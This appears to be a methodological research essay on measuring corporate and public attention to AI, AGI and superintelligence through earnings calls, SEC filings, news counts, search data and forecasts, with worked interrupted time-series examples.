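The share of these sentences that mentioned AI was near zero before ChatGPT. It rose quickly in 2023, levelled off in 2024 and rose again in 2025. Monsanto, in *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*, puts the share at 1.5% in the last quarter of 2022 and 15.6% in the last quarter of 2025. FactSet's series also levelled off in 2024, which is reassuring because the two series use different companies and methods.

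About 95% of the AI sentences concerned future gains, compared with 74% of the other productivity sentences. The pattern was the same in 2023 and 2025. If companies had begun to see large gains from AI by 2025, more managers would probably have described those gains in the past tense. American productivity growth was also weak. A standard measure, which adjusts for how intensively companies use their workers and equipment, grew by only 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026.

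The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the researchers used a small language model to classify the sentences and report no comparison with human readers. If the model tended to classify sentences like "AI is helping us become more efficient" as statements about the future, the 95% would be too high. But such errors are less likely to explain the gap between AI sentences and other sentences, since the same model classified both.

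These forward-looking sentences are the closest thing to a forecast in the call data, but they only concern companies' own efficiency. A chief executive who expects AI to speed up invoicing next year may think AGI is five years away or impossible.

In the St. Louis Fed's *AI Optimism and Uncertainty* (2024), Kalyani, Ozkan and colleagues found that sentences mentioning AI on earnings calls had increased more than fivefold one year after ChatGPT's release. More than 30% of these sentences were optimistic, 10% pessimistic and the rest neutral. Companies also expressed more uncertainty about AI than before.

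In a follow-up, researchers at the St. Louis Fed asked whether the positive talk was "cheap talk", and compared it with what companies actually invested. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) uses a similar comparison. Its economists took every sentence with one of 14 phrases, including "AI", "ChatGPT" and "neural network", and calculated

AI sentiment = (positive words − negative words in those sentences) ÷ all sentences in the call

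A company counted as AI-positive if its score was more than one standard deviation above the average for 2012 to 2025. The share of AI-positive companies rose from near zero in 2016 to almost 25% by the third quarter of 2025. A company can reach the threshold by speaking about AI more warmly or just more often, so the measure doesn't separate optimism from attention.

In the first three quarters of 2025, total investment by AI-positive companies grew about 25 percentage points faster than investment by the others. AI-positive companies added 11 percentage points to the growth of all public companies' investment in buildings and equipment in 2025. Ten of those points came from AI-positive companies in the top 1% of all companies by assets, mostly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The companies building data centres are therefore clearly investing in AI as well as talking about it. Many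 smaller AI-positive companies did not raise their investment much, but they may be renting computing power from the large ones, which wouldn't appear as their own investment.

### Comparing calls with research papers

A manager can mention AI repeatedly on an earnings call without describing anything the company does. Soto (2025), in *Research in Commotion*, tried to separate technical substance from such talk by measuring how closely a call resembles computer science research.

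Soto, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, began with the titles and abstracts of the 100 most cited computer science papers from each year between 2001 and 2024. He used a language model to turn each abstract, and each response by a company's representatives on a call, into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. Such a list is called a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A call's score, the AIR Index, is the average over all R responses:

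AIR Index = (1/R) × Σ cosine similarity (response, average of the past three years' papers)

The comparison papers change every year because the field's vocabulary changes. A 2023 response from Cerence, which makes AI software for cars, was among the highest scorers because it discussed large language models and the design they are built on. A 2019 Nvidia call also scored highly because it discussed particular language models that few investors had heard of at the time.

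Soto then tested whether investors reward such talk. For each of 4,589 companies, he estimated the share return that would ordinarily have followed the call and subtracted it from the actual return. A call one standard deviation higher on the index was associated with an extra gain of 0.24 percentage points in one day. The effect was still detectable after 30 days but not after 60. A simple count of the phrases "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" had no significant effect. After a sharp rise in the index, spending on equipment and buildings grew about one percentage point faster for roughly a year, but productivity and employment did not change detectably.

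Soto concludes that investors value substance over buzzwords. His results support this only in part, because his buzzword count leaves out "AI", the term most people use and the one FactSet counts. Investors could therefore still reward companies for saying "AI". The index also measures closeness to computer science in general, as he acknowledges, so talk about encryption could score as AI. One of his examples from 2015 is a drug company describing a "big data approach" to cancer. A company could probably also raise its score by scripting technical language, without doing any research.

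The index differs in timing from the keyword counts, having risen steadily from 2018. Soto found a lasting upward shift between 2019 and 2022 in nearly every industry. Only educational services and computing infrastructure had a further shift around ChatGPT's release. Technical discussion of this kind was already growing while "AI" was still almost absent from talk about productivity.

### Why executives mention AI

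Some managers mention AI because their company uses or sells it. Elisa uses it to automate marketing, and Alphabet was spending billions of dollars on it. Others mention it because they were asked about it or noticed that their competitors mention it. Grand language is also fashionable on calls in general. In MarketWatch's *Corporate America hunts for 'generational' growth in AI* (2026), executives describe AI as a "generational" shift, and use the same word for a boom in trading cards and for flights to Fort Lauderdale.

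Talk on calls can be much more confident than opinion inside companies. Monsanto contrasts the St. Louis Fed's findings with a survey of chief information officers by Logicalis, a technology services company. In that survey, 94% said their organisation's appetite for AI had grown over the past year, but 51% thought their organisation was introducing AI too fast, and 55% weren't confident it had a clear plan for the next two or three years.

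Companies may also mention AI in the hope of raising their share price. Soto points to the internet boom of the late 1990s, when companies adopted fashionable names to attract investors. But mentioning AI does not guarantee a higher price. Alphabet's call had the most mentions in Reuters' count for January 2024, and its shares fell by as much as 7% the next day because investors disliked the cost of its AI projects.

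FactSet's reports compare the share prices of companies that mentioned "AI" with those of companies that didn't. In December 2025, Butters found that the companies that mentioned it were clearly ahead. Three months later, Butters (2026) found the opposite in *More Than 65% of S&P 500 Earnings Calls for Q4 Cited "AI"*.

| Calls | Price change from | Measure | Mentioned "AI" | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
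| Q3 2025 | 31 December 2024 | Average | 13.9% | 5.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 31 December 2025 | Average | 1.5% | 5.6% |
| Q1 2026 | 31 December 2025 | Average | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Q1 2026 | 31 December 2025 | Median | 5.5% | 6.2% |

The last two rows use the same companies and dates. Companies that mentioned "AI" did better on average, probably because a small number of them made very large gains. The typical company did slightly better if it hadn't mentioned AI.

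Even a consistent lead would not show that investors reward companies for saying "AI". The group that mentions "AI" includes almost every technology company, so the comparison partly measures how technology shares did against the rest of the market. The price changes also cover a period that starts well before most of the calls. If a company's shares rose in January because it sells AI chips, and it talked about AI on a call in May, the January rise would still count toward the group's lead.

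A better test would compare companies in the same industry over the day or two after each call, as Soto did, but with "AI" as the buzzword. It should count only mentions in the prepared remarks, since investors may react differently when a manager brings up AI unprompted than when an analyst asks about it.

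## Finding AGI and superintelligence in company statements

By early 2026, managers or analysts mentioned AI on about two-thirds of S&P 500 earnings calls. AGI is much rarer in company statements, and the clearest evidence of this is in written documents. Publicly traded American companies must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, including an annual report (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (10-Q) and announcements of important news (8-K).

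### The AGI Disclosure Index

The Motley Fool's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026) presents an index of AGI-related language in SEC filings from January 2023 to 14 October 2026. The Motley Fool, which sells investment advice, compared this index with mentions of AI at the 515 companies in the S&P 500 or the Nasdaq-100, a stock index of large Nasdaq-listed companies.

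| Companies and documents | Cited AI | Used AGI-related language |
|---|---|---|
| The 515 large companies, annual reports filed in 2026 | 437 (85%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| The same companies, any filing since January 2023 | – | 7 (1.4%) |
| Companies of all sizes, any filing since January 2023 | – | 29 |

The one company in the first row is Meta. That row is the fair comparison because both of its figures cover the same companies, documents and year. Comparing 437 with 29 would make the gap look much smaller than it is, because 22 of the 29 companies are outside the two indexes and the count of 29 covers almost four years and every type of filing. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed filings from more than 7,000 companies, so 29 is probably well under 1% of all companies that file.

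The term AI itself has spread quickly through annual reports. According to The Motley Fool, 36% of large companies cited it in 2023 and 85% in 2025. These are probably the financial years the reports cover, as 85% is also the figure for reports filed in 2026. Among the 7,000 companies in the other study, the share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024.

The index uses five terms: "artificial general intelligence", "AGI", "superintelligence", "superintelligent" and "artificial superintelligence". The last is redundant because any text that contains it also contains "superintelligence". The list leaves out "human-level AI", "powerful AI" and the two-word spelling "super intelligence". The two-word spelling mattered little until President Trump's renaming order, two weeks before the index ends, but anyone who extends the index will have to check hits on that spelling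 by hand.

The Motley Fool counted a term only where a company was discussing its own risks, products, strategy, spending, investments or contracts. This should exclude uses of "AGI" to mean adjusted gross income, but it also excludes passing mentions. If the 437 companies were counted for mentioning AI in any context, the comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between AI and AGI mentions, but this can't account for most of it. Even if 20 more of the large companies had mentioned AGI in passing, the share would be about 4%.

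Of the 29 companies, eight first used AGI-related language in the 30 months through June 2025 and 21 in the next 15 and a half months, or about five times as many per month. The total is cumulative, so it can only rise, and a company that wrote about AGI once in 2023 counts as much as one that does so every quarter. It would be more informative to count the companies that use this language in each year. It would also help to count each term separately, because several executives were moving away from "AGI" during those same months.

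Fourteen companies described AGI as an opportunity and six as a risk, so at least nine did neither. This balance may depend on the type of filing as much as on what companies think. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 8-K filings about AI and found that around two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. But companies increasingly mention AI in the risk section of their annual reports, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026). Six of the seven large companies in the index used AGI-related language only outside their annual reports, where a positive tone is more likely.

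### How filings differ from speech

Lawyers, accountants and managers draft an annual report, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify it. Under Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act, investors who relied on a false or misleading statement in a filed document can sue for their losses. General anti-fraud rules also apply to calls, interviews and social media posts, but nobody has to certify a podcast interview, and usually far fewer people check its wording.

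A press release attached to an 8-K falls somewhere between the two. In its January 2026 earnings release, Meta (2026) quoted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as looking forward to "advancing personal superintelligence" that year. On the accompanying form, Meta (2026) said the release was furnished, not "filed" for the purposes of Section 18. The Motley Fool describes a similar release from July 2025 as filed with the SEC, as most people would. Still, an index that includes these releases mixes promotional quotations with text that carries more legal risk for companies.

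Even the formal parts of a filing are poor evidence of what managers expect. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026 warns readers not to rely too heavily on its forward-looking statements, and its risk factors take up about 37 of 96 pages. Companies have good reason to list every danger they can think of, since shareholders may sue over one they left out. A company may therefore mention AGI in its risk factors as a precaution, even if its managers think AGI is very unlikely. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* found that many disclosures about AI risk were generic or gave little detail on what the company was doing about it.

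Reports that don't mention AGI are just as hard to interpret. Companies have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a supermarket chain whose directors expect AGI in 2035 has little reason to say so in its 2026 annual report. 514 of the 515 reports don't mention AGI, but this doesn't show that the managers of those companies think it is far off.

Executives are more willing to discuss dates when they are speaking. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, said on a podcast in June 2025 that AGI was possible shortly after 2030, the Motley Fool reports. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told an interviewer, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who made a similar claim, specified a definition or a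 test. Fortune (2026) reports a more cynical view, that technology companies like the term because its vagueness makes it easy to claim progress. Interviews are the better place to look for beliefs about AGI's arrival, provided the analyst also records what the speaker meant by AGI and what commercial interest the speaker had.

### "Superintelligence" on Meta's July 2025 call

A single count can miss which term a company uses and who uses it. The transcript of Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), held on 30 July, never mentions "AGI" but contains "superintelligence" 20 times. Zuckerberg said "superintelligence" 15 times, three analysts said it four times between them, and the chief financial officer, Susan Li, said it once.

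| Main purpose | Uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | 1 | "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way" |
| Goal, or the work of reaching it | 9 | Bringing "personal superintelligence to everyone" |
| Expected effects | 5 | Making people more creative, or raising new safety concerns |
| Name | 2 | Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's new AI division |
| Timing | 3 | Whether superintelligence or holograms would come first |

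Some uses could go in more than one row. The sentence with the definition, for instance, also describes superintelligence as "now in sight".

None of the 20 uses includes an arrival date. Zuckerberg spoke most clearly about timing when answering an analyst who hadn't used the word. He said the assumptions of fastest progress had so far been the most accurate, which suggests he expected superintelligence fairly soon. But he was talking about "really strong AI or Superintelligence or whatever you want to call it", a much looser idea than the definition in his prepared remarks.

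In the same answer he said that superintelligence would shape Meta's systems "sooner rather than later", over a few years rather than a quarter or two. Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* reported this as a prediction that superintelligence itself was coming sooner rather than later and was probably years away. That reading is plausible, but Zuckerberg was describing effects on the company's systems, which could begin before AI surpassed people in every way. The transcript is therefore a better source for predictions than news coverage.

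Meta's spending is only slightly better evidence of belief. The company planned capital expenditure of $66–72 billion for 2025, and Zuckerberg said it was investing because it believed superintelligence would improve everything Meta does. But Li said that AI for advertising and recommendations was already earning strong returns, and that Meta was building infrastructure that it could put to different uses. Much of the spending could therefore make sense even to someone who doubted that superintelligence was near.

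Six months later, Zuckerberg used "superintelligence" with a different emphasis. In his opening remarks on Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), he said the word three times, down from eight in July, and each time in the phrase "personal superintelligence". He spoke of AI that understands a user's history, interests and relationships, and called 2026 "a big year for delivering personal superintelligence". He was probably describing a product, but a coder who applied July's definition would record a forecast that AI would surpass people in every way within the year.

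### Building a series from transcripts

There seems to be no good published series counting mentions of "AGI" or "superintelligence" across earnings calls. Data companies may have unpublished ones, since anyone with a full set of transcripts could produce the counts in an afternoon. Keeping one company from dominating the result is harder, as this invented example shows.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 |
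|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions at a company with a "Superintelligence" division | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Mentions at all other companies | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total mentions | 4 | 24 | 13 |
| Other companies with a mention | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| All companies with a mention | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Total mentions rise sixfold and then fall by almost half in the third quarter. Nothing changes at the other companies until that quarter, when the number that mention superintelligence doubles. A chart of total mentions would therefore show a decline even though more companies were mentioning superintelligence.

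Counting each company once reduces the distortion from division names but doesn't remove it. A company with a "Superintelligence" division will probably appear in every quarter, even if its finance chief only mentions hiring there. In Meta's October 2025 earnings release, reproduced by Earnings Whispers (2025), Zuckerberg said that "Meta Superintelligence Labs is off to a great start", which is a comment about a department. The count would also include suppliers that name the division as a customer.

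To build a sound series, an analyst would take the companies that were in the S&P 500 each quarter and search their transcripts for each term separately. She would tag names such as "Meta Superintelligence Labs", exclude them from the main count, and separate prepared remarks, questions and answers. On Meta's July call, "superintelligence" came up nine times in prepared remarks and 11 times in the question session. Four of Zuckerberg's seven uses in that session followed questions that contained the word.

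There should be few enough hits for her to read them all and sort them by purpose, as in the table for Meta's call. She should then publish the number of companies and the total mentions, and give both figures again with the largest contributor excluded. While the numbers are this small, listing the companies also helps, because naming the two newcomers describes a rise from one to three better than reporting that mentions have tripled.

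### Building a series from SEC filings

Filings are easier to obtain. The OECD notes that the SEC's database, EDGAR, is free to search and download. Its full-text search goes back to 2001 and includes press releases attached to 8-Ks, but few call transcripts, because companies don't normally have to file them. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* also comes with a free web tool for extracting passages by keyword.

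The analyst should keep annual reports, quarterly reports and 8-Ks in separate series, because their tones differ, and divide each count by the number of companies that filed that form in the same period. The search returns documents, so she needs to group them by company, using each filer's SEC identification number. Investment funds also file, but a fund's description of the shares it buys isn't a company's statement about its own plans.

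Companies also often copy risk factors from one report to the next, so a single paragraph about AGI could produce four hits a year without anyone having reconsidered it. Recording when a company adds, rewords or removes each passage would better show what managers and their lawyers decided.

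## Dating the rise and judging ChatGPT's share in it

AGI mentions might have risen from 2022 to 2023 even without ChatGPT, so a higher count alone doesn't establish its effect. To measure that effect, an analyst has to estimate what the count would have been if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Interrupted time-series analysis makes this estimate by extending the earlier trend past the release date, then measures how far the actual counts depart from it.

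Medical researchers often use the method to evaluate new laws. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini demonstrate it in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (2016), using Italy's January 2005 ban on smoking in public places. From 59 months of hospital records, they estimate that the ban reduced admissions for acute heart problems by about 11%.

### The equation, on an invented series

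The basic equation is

Y = b0 + b1 × T + b2 × X + b3 × (T − T0) × X

Y is the count in a given month, and T is the number of months since the series began. X is 0 before the release and 1 afterwards, and T0 is the value of T in the first month after the release. The coefficient b0 is the starting level of the series, b1 is the monthly rise before the release, b2 is the jump at the release, and b3 is the change in the monthly rise after the release.

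Suppose a fixed group of newspapers publishes these numbers of articles containing "AGI". ChatGPT came out on the last day of November, so December is the first month after its release.

| Before | Articles | After | Articles | Earlier trend continued | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 20 | December 2022 | 54 | 44 | 10 |
| July | 24 | January 2023 | 61 | 48 | 13 |
| August | 28 | February | 68 | 52 | 16 |
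| September | 32 | March | 75 | 56 | 19 |
| October | 36 | April | 82 | 60 | 22 |
| November | 40 | May | 89 | 64 | 25 |
| Average | 30 | Average | 71.5 | 54 | 17.5 |

Counting June as month 0 makes December month 6, and the equation becomes

Y = 20 + 4T + 10X + 3(T − 6)X

The count was already growing by four articles a month. It jumped by ten at the release and then grew by seven a month.

ChatGPT's release added an estimated 17.5 articles a month, out of a total rise of 41.5 between the two averages. If the earlier trend had continued, the average would have risen from 30 to 54 anyway, so 24 of the 41.5 articles, or 58%, were unrelated to the release.

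The T0 in the last term is easy to leave out. The 2016 tutorial omitted it, and Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) published a corrigendum. Without T0, b2 measures the gap between the two trend lines at month 0 instead of at the release. For the invented series, b2 would be −8, and an analyst who read it as the change at the release would report a fall in the month when the count jumped.

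Real counts scatter around the line, so software has to estimate the four numbers, and twelve months of data are too few to estimate them very precisely. Counts in neighbouring months also tend to be similar, which statisticians call autocorrelation. *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies* notes that the analysis usually has to adjust for this. Otherwise, the margins of error are typically too narrow. For "AGI" in American data, the analyst also has to allow for the tax season, which requires several years of data from before the release.

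An analyst should decide what kind of change to look for before seeing the data. ChatGPT might have caused a jump, a steeper trend, a delayed rise or a temporary burst, and someone who tries all of these and keeps the best fit will often find an effect in random variation. *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025) tested 175 headline features against two release dates, in 350 separate models. If neither release had changed anything, about 17 of those models would still show an effect at the usual 5% threshold, unless the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Testing eight AGI terms in five countries creates the same problem. The analyst can check for false positives by running the same test on dates when nothing relevant happened, such as the end of April 2021. If it finds breaks there too, a break at ChatGPT's release is weak evidence that ChatGPT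 had an effect.

### Which earlier trend to extend

The result depends heavily on the trend before the release, and researchers disagree about what that trend was. Ryazanov and colleagues cite several studies in which news coverage of AI began rising steeply between 2014 and 2016. In one, about 40% of mentions of AI from 1991 to 2018 came from the final year. But another study found that coverage in leading English-language outlets had declined since 2018. If coverage was falling before ChatGPT, comparing average coverage before and after the release understates ChatGPT's effect.

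Searches for AI may have been rising in the months before ChatGPT's release, since AI Impacts measured their growth from the arrival of DALL-E 2 in spring 2022. Ryazanov and colleagues found a sixfold increase in news articles using a simple before-and-after comparison, and they don't claim that ChatGPT caused it. An increase that large would be hard to explain by an existing trend, but the comparison can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of everything else that happened in the following six months.

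Projections of the earlier trend become less reliable the further an analyst extends them. In the invented series, a rise of four articles a month would bring the count to 232 by November 2026, almost 12 times the level of June 2022. Nobody has good reason to believe that figure, or to believe that growth would have stopped. The method can therefore help estimate ChatGPT's effect in early 2023, but not the share of AGI talk in late 2026 that is due to ChatGPT.

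### The crowded months after the release

The method works best when nothing else happens around the same time. The six months after ChatGPT's release were unusually busy:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 6–7 February 2023 | Google introduces its chatbot Bard, and Microsoft an updated Bing search engine |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems |
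| 29 March | Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, argues in *Time* for shutting down its development |
| Early May | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI |
| 4 May | The White House meets the heads of large technology companies |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction |

The March letter asked laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 (*Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, 2025). The May statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and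 After a Public Event*, 2026).

A test that allows for only one break, at ChatGPT's release, can attribute the effect of these later events to ChatGPT. Suppose a newspaper publishes 30 articles a month about AI and human extinction until February 2023, and 60 a month from March to May. Nothing changed in December, but the average for the six months after the release is 45, an apparent rise of 50%. Fitting the equation to these numbers gives a drop of about four articles in December followed by growth of almost eight a month, so a sudden change in March looks like a gradual response to ChatGPT. Plotting the data would reveal the mistake. Adding a second break in March would fix it, though a monthly series still couldn't separate the effect of GPT-4 from that of the letter or Yudkowsky's article.

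Weekly or daily data can separate some of these events. A control series can also help if ChatGPT affected it much less than the main series. Good controls for AI are hard to find, because even an article about quantum computing in 2023 was quite likely to mention ChatGPT.

### What moved in December and what moved in spring

The sources on timing counted different things. Searches for OpenAI rose first, increasing about 15-fold in the United States within three months. News coverage grew more slowly. Karanouh found that headlines about ChatGPT and AI increased sharply from December 2022 to March 2023, and linked the continuing growth to new products such as the updated Bing. Bruinsma and colleagues found that the increase in Swedish opinion pages began in January. A model that allowed only for an immediate jump would fit both the headline and the opinion-page data badly.

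Different subjects also peaked at different times. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* sorted 24,827 articles into topics and found that coverage of companies' technical development spiked in the weeks of 12 and 19 February 2023, soon after the launches of Bard and the new Bing. Articles on regulation and security surged in the week of 7 May. The researchers suggest the White House meeting may explain that surge, but Hinton had left Google only days earlier, and weekly totals can't separate the effects of the two events. Because the researchers collected articles by searching for names such as "ChatGPT", their data can show when topics peaked in 2023 but don't allow a fair comparison with 2022.

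Attention to the risk of human extinction seems to have risen mainly in spring 2023. AI Impacts saw no clear jump in searches for AI alignment during ChatGPT's first three months. Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, dates the rapid increase in interest in existential risk to the weeks after GPT-4's release. The timing of the rise in attention to AGI itself is unknown, because Ryazanov and colleagues give no monthly figures for articles that mention it. The increase they found could have come in December, in March or gradually.

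ChatGPT may have contributed even to a rise that began in March. By the time of the pause letter, millions of people had used the program, and newspapers had reason to put a warning about AI on the front page. *Why They're Worried* (2023), based on interviews with people who signed the letter, credits the letter with starting a mainstream discussion of poorly understood AI tools. Several signatories had hoped for such a discussion. Joe Kwon said he would be happy if the letter drew public attention to the risks, even if no pause followed. Many signatories were more worried about present problems than about extinction.

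An estimate of ChatGPT's total effect should not subtract everything the letters added, because without ChatGPT they might have been ignored or never written. Subtracting all of it is appropriate only when estimating ChatGPT's direct effect. Published estimates rarely make clear which effect they measure, and analysts cannot use a statistical test to choose between the two.

### Grunewald's study of search data

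In 2023 many critics argued that talk of extinction was distracting from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions by algorithms. Grunewald noticed that hardly anyone on either side had looked for evidence, and late that year he examined several kinds, including Google searches from January 2022 on.

He assumed a simple chain of causes. General interest in AI affects both interest in existential risk and interest in a current harm, and interest in existential risk may itself raise or lower interest in the current harm. Unmeasured causes act on all three, but the model assumes that these causes are independent of one another. In its simplest form, such a model is

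interest in a current harm = a + b × interest in existential risk + c × general interest in AI + everything else

Grunewald measured each kind of interest in standard deviations, a unit based on how much a series usually varies. The key number, b, is the expected change in interest in the current harm when interest in existential risk rises by one standard deviation and general interest in AI stays the same.

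He estimated b for 14 harms, critics and organisations. For ten of them the 95% range included zero. These are the other four:

| Subject | Estimate of b | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender, a critic of AI hype | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| "AI ethics" | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

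These effects are modest. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations would take a subject from a typical week to one busier than about 62% of weeks. Copyright is also a poor test, as Grunewald notes, because most people who search for it aren't thinking about AI.

The estimates would be causal only if the model were correct, and Grunewald says it isn't. There are probably other, unmeasured causes. For example, a reporter covering the pause letter might quote Bender, and readers might then look up both her and existential risk. Searches for the two would rise together although neither caused the other, and b would be positive. Grunewald checked the model by confirming that interest in existential risk was associated with more searches for people who warn about it, such as Yudkowsky (+0.1) and the computer scientist Stuart Russell (+0.3). But news stories that mentioned both the risk and the person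 would produce the same result.

His simpler comparison is easier to interpret. Interest in "AI ethics" was one standard deviation higher after the spring of 2023 than between ChatGPT's release and that spring, and interest in copyright was 1.3 standard deviations higher. Talk of extinction clearly didn't stop people from taking an interest in these subjects, though their interest might have grown more without it.

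Later research supports him on individual readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which 10,800 participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. Because the headlines were part of an experiment, outside news can't explain the difference between the groups. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show whether talk of extinction influences funding or what regulators work on.

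Grunewald's data are less informative about ChatGPT. His model treats interest in existential risk as given and estimates what followed from it, so it can't show how much of that interest ChatGPT created. He also put every series on its own scale, so his results can't show whether existential risk attracted more searches than copyright. They do give some indication of how long the interest lasted, since by late 2023 interest in existential risk and in the people who warn about it had fallen from its spring peak.

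### Later waves

Several more bursts of attention have followed, and their reported sizes differ enormously:

| Date | Event | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike resigns from OpenAI | 6.1 million views |
| October 2025 | Statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence | Over 50,000 signatures |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
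| July 2026 | AI company employees ask the US government to support ways of pacing AI development | Over 1,100 signatures |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Over 115 million views |

*AISN 65 Measuring Automation and Superintelligence* gives the first figure for the October 2025 statement and describes the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from left and right. Signatures show how many people supported the text but not how many heard about it, and there seems to be no published search or news series that would show its reach.

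Lichtenberg gives the view counts for Leike and Sharma, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the latest count for Coxon. One person can view a post several times, so the 115 million views of Coxon's opening post represent fewer than 115 million people. The count also depends on which post an analyst uses, because Coxon wrote a series of linked posts. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows a later one with 24.1 million views on 10 September, about a fifth of the opening post's total.

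Coxon's post still drew about 19 times as many views as Leike's. Lichtenberg suggests that the public had become more receptive because opposition to data centres had grown into a majority view in early 2026. He also cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who describe how repetition can make a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true. On either explanation, the size of the response is poor evidence that Coxon's warning was better founded than the earlier ones.

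The story stayed in the news for at least two and a half weeks. The Associated Press covered it on 9 September in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). On 15 September, Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) reported a warning from Josh Engels, who had recently left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team. On 26 September, the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026) that Robert O'Callahan, who had worked on chips at Google and thought AI was advancing too fast, had resigned.

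Each resignation was a new event, so these reports don't show that interest in any one of them lasted. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* led with Coxon on 15 September, but its next two issues led with talks between the United States and China and with an agreement between six AI companies and the White House. Newsletters have to cover new subjects, so this is only weak evidence that attention had moved on.

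### Telling a spike from a higher level

In the invented series below, a newspaper normally publishes ten articles a month about superintelligence. A famous researcher then resigns.

| Months after the resignation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 42 | 26 | 18 | 14 | 12 | 11 | 20.5 |
| Lasting rise | 42 | 26 | 22 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

The spike's extra articles halve every month, from 32 to one, while coverage in the lasting rise settles at twice its old level. The two series are identical for the first two months and hard to tell apart in the third. A model that allows only for a permanent jump would show both as lasting increases, because coverage during the spike also averages about double the old level.

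To tell them apart, an analyst can fit a temporary rise and a permanent one in the same model:

extra articles = L + S × (1/2)^(t / h)

Here t is the number of months since the event, L is the lasting increase, S is the part that fades and h is the time that part takes to halve. The spike has L = 0, S = 32 and h = 1. With only a few months of data, many combinations of L and h fit about equally well, so it is better to wait for more data. A simpler method is to leave out the first three months and compare the following year with the trend from before the event.

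On that test, the rise of "AI" on earnings calls was lasting, since FactSet counted almost twice as many calls mentioning it in early 2026 as in mid-2023. The interest in existential risk that Grunewald measured looks more like a spike. It is too early to judge September 2026, because only October and November are complete. President Trump's renaming order also affects counts of "superintelligence" in both months, so "AGI" and "human extinction" would be safer terms for testing whether the attention lasts.

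## Testing the counts against beliefs about arrival dates

Attention to AGI could rise and stay high without anyone changing the date they expect it to arrive. To check whether expectations changed too, an analyst needs a series of people's forecasts of that date and a fair way to compare it with the counts. The forecasts don't have to be right, since even a badly wrong one records what someone believed when they made it.

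### Who has stated a date

The forecasting site Metaculus has one of the longest series of forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* opened in August 2020, and about 1,900 volunteers have answered it, with the option to change their answers at any time. In late 2026 their median was 15 April 2030. According to The Decoder, to count as AGI a single system has to withstand questioning by someone trying to expose it as a machine, have robotic skills such as assembling a car from instructions, show expertise in various fields and pass hard intelligence tests.

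80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts, finds this definition too strict because a system that could do most office work from home might still fail the car task. It also finds the definition too loose, since a system could pass every test and still be unable to work on a long project or have a new scientific idea. The review also notes that Metaculus forecasters seem unusually interested in AI.

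AI Impacts surveyed published AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 about when AI might be able to do every task better than people. In 2023 the median answer was a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

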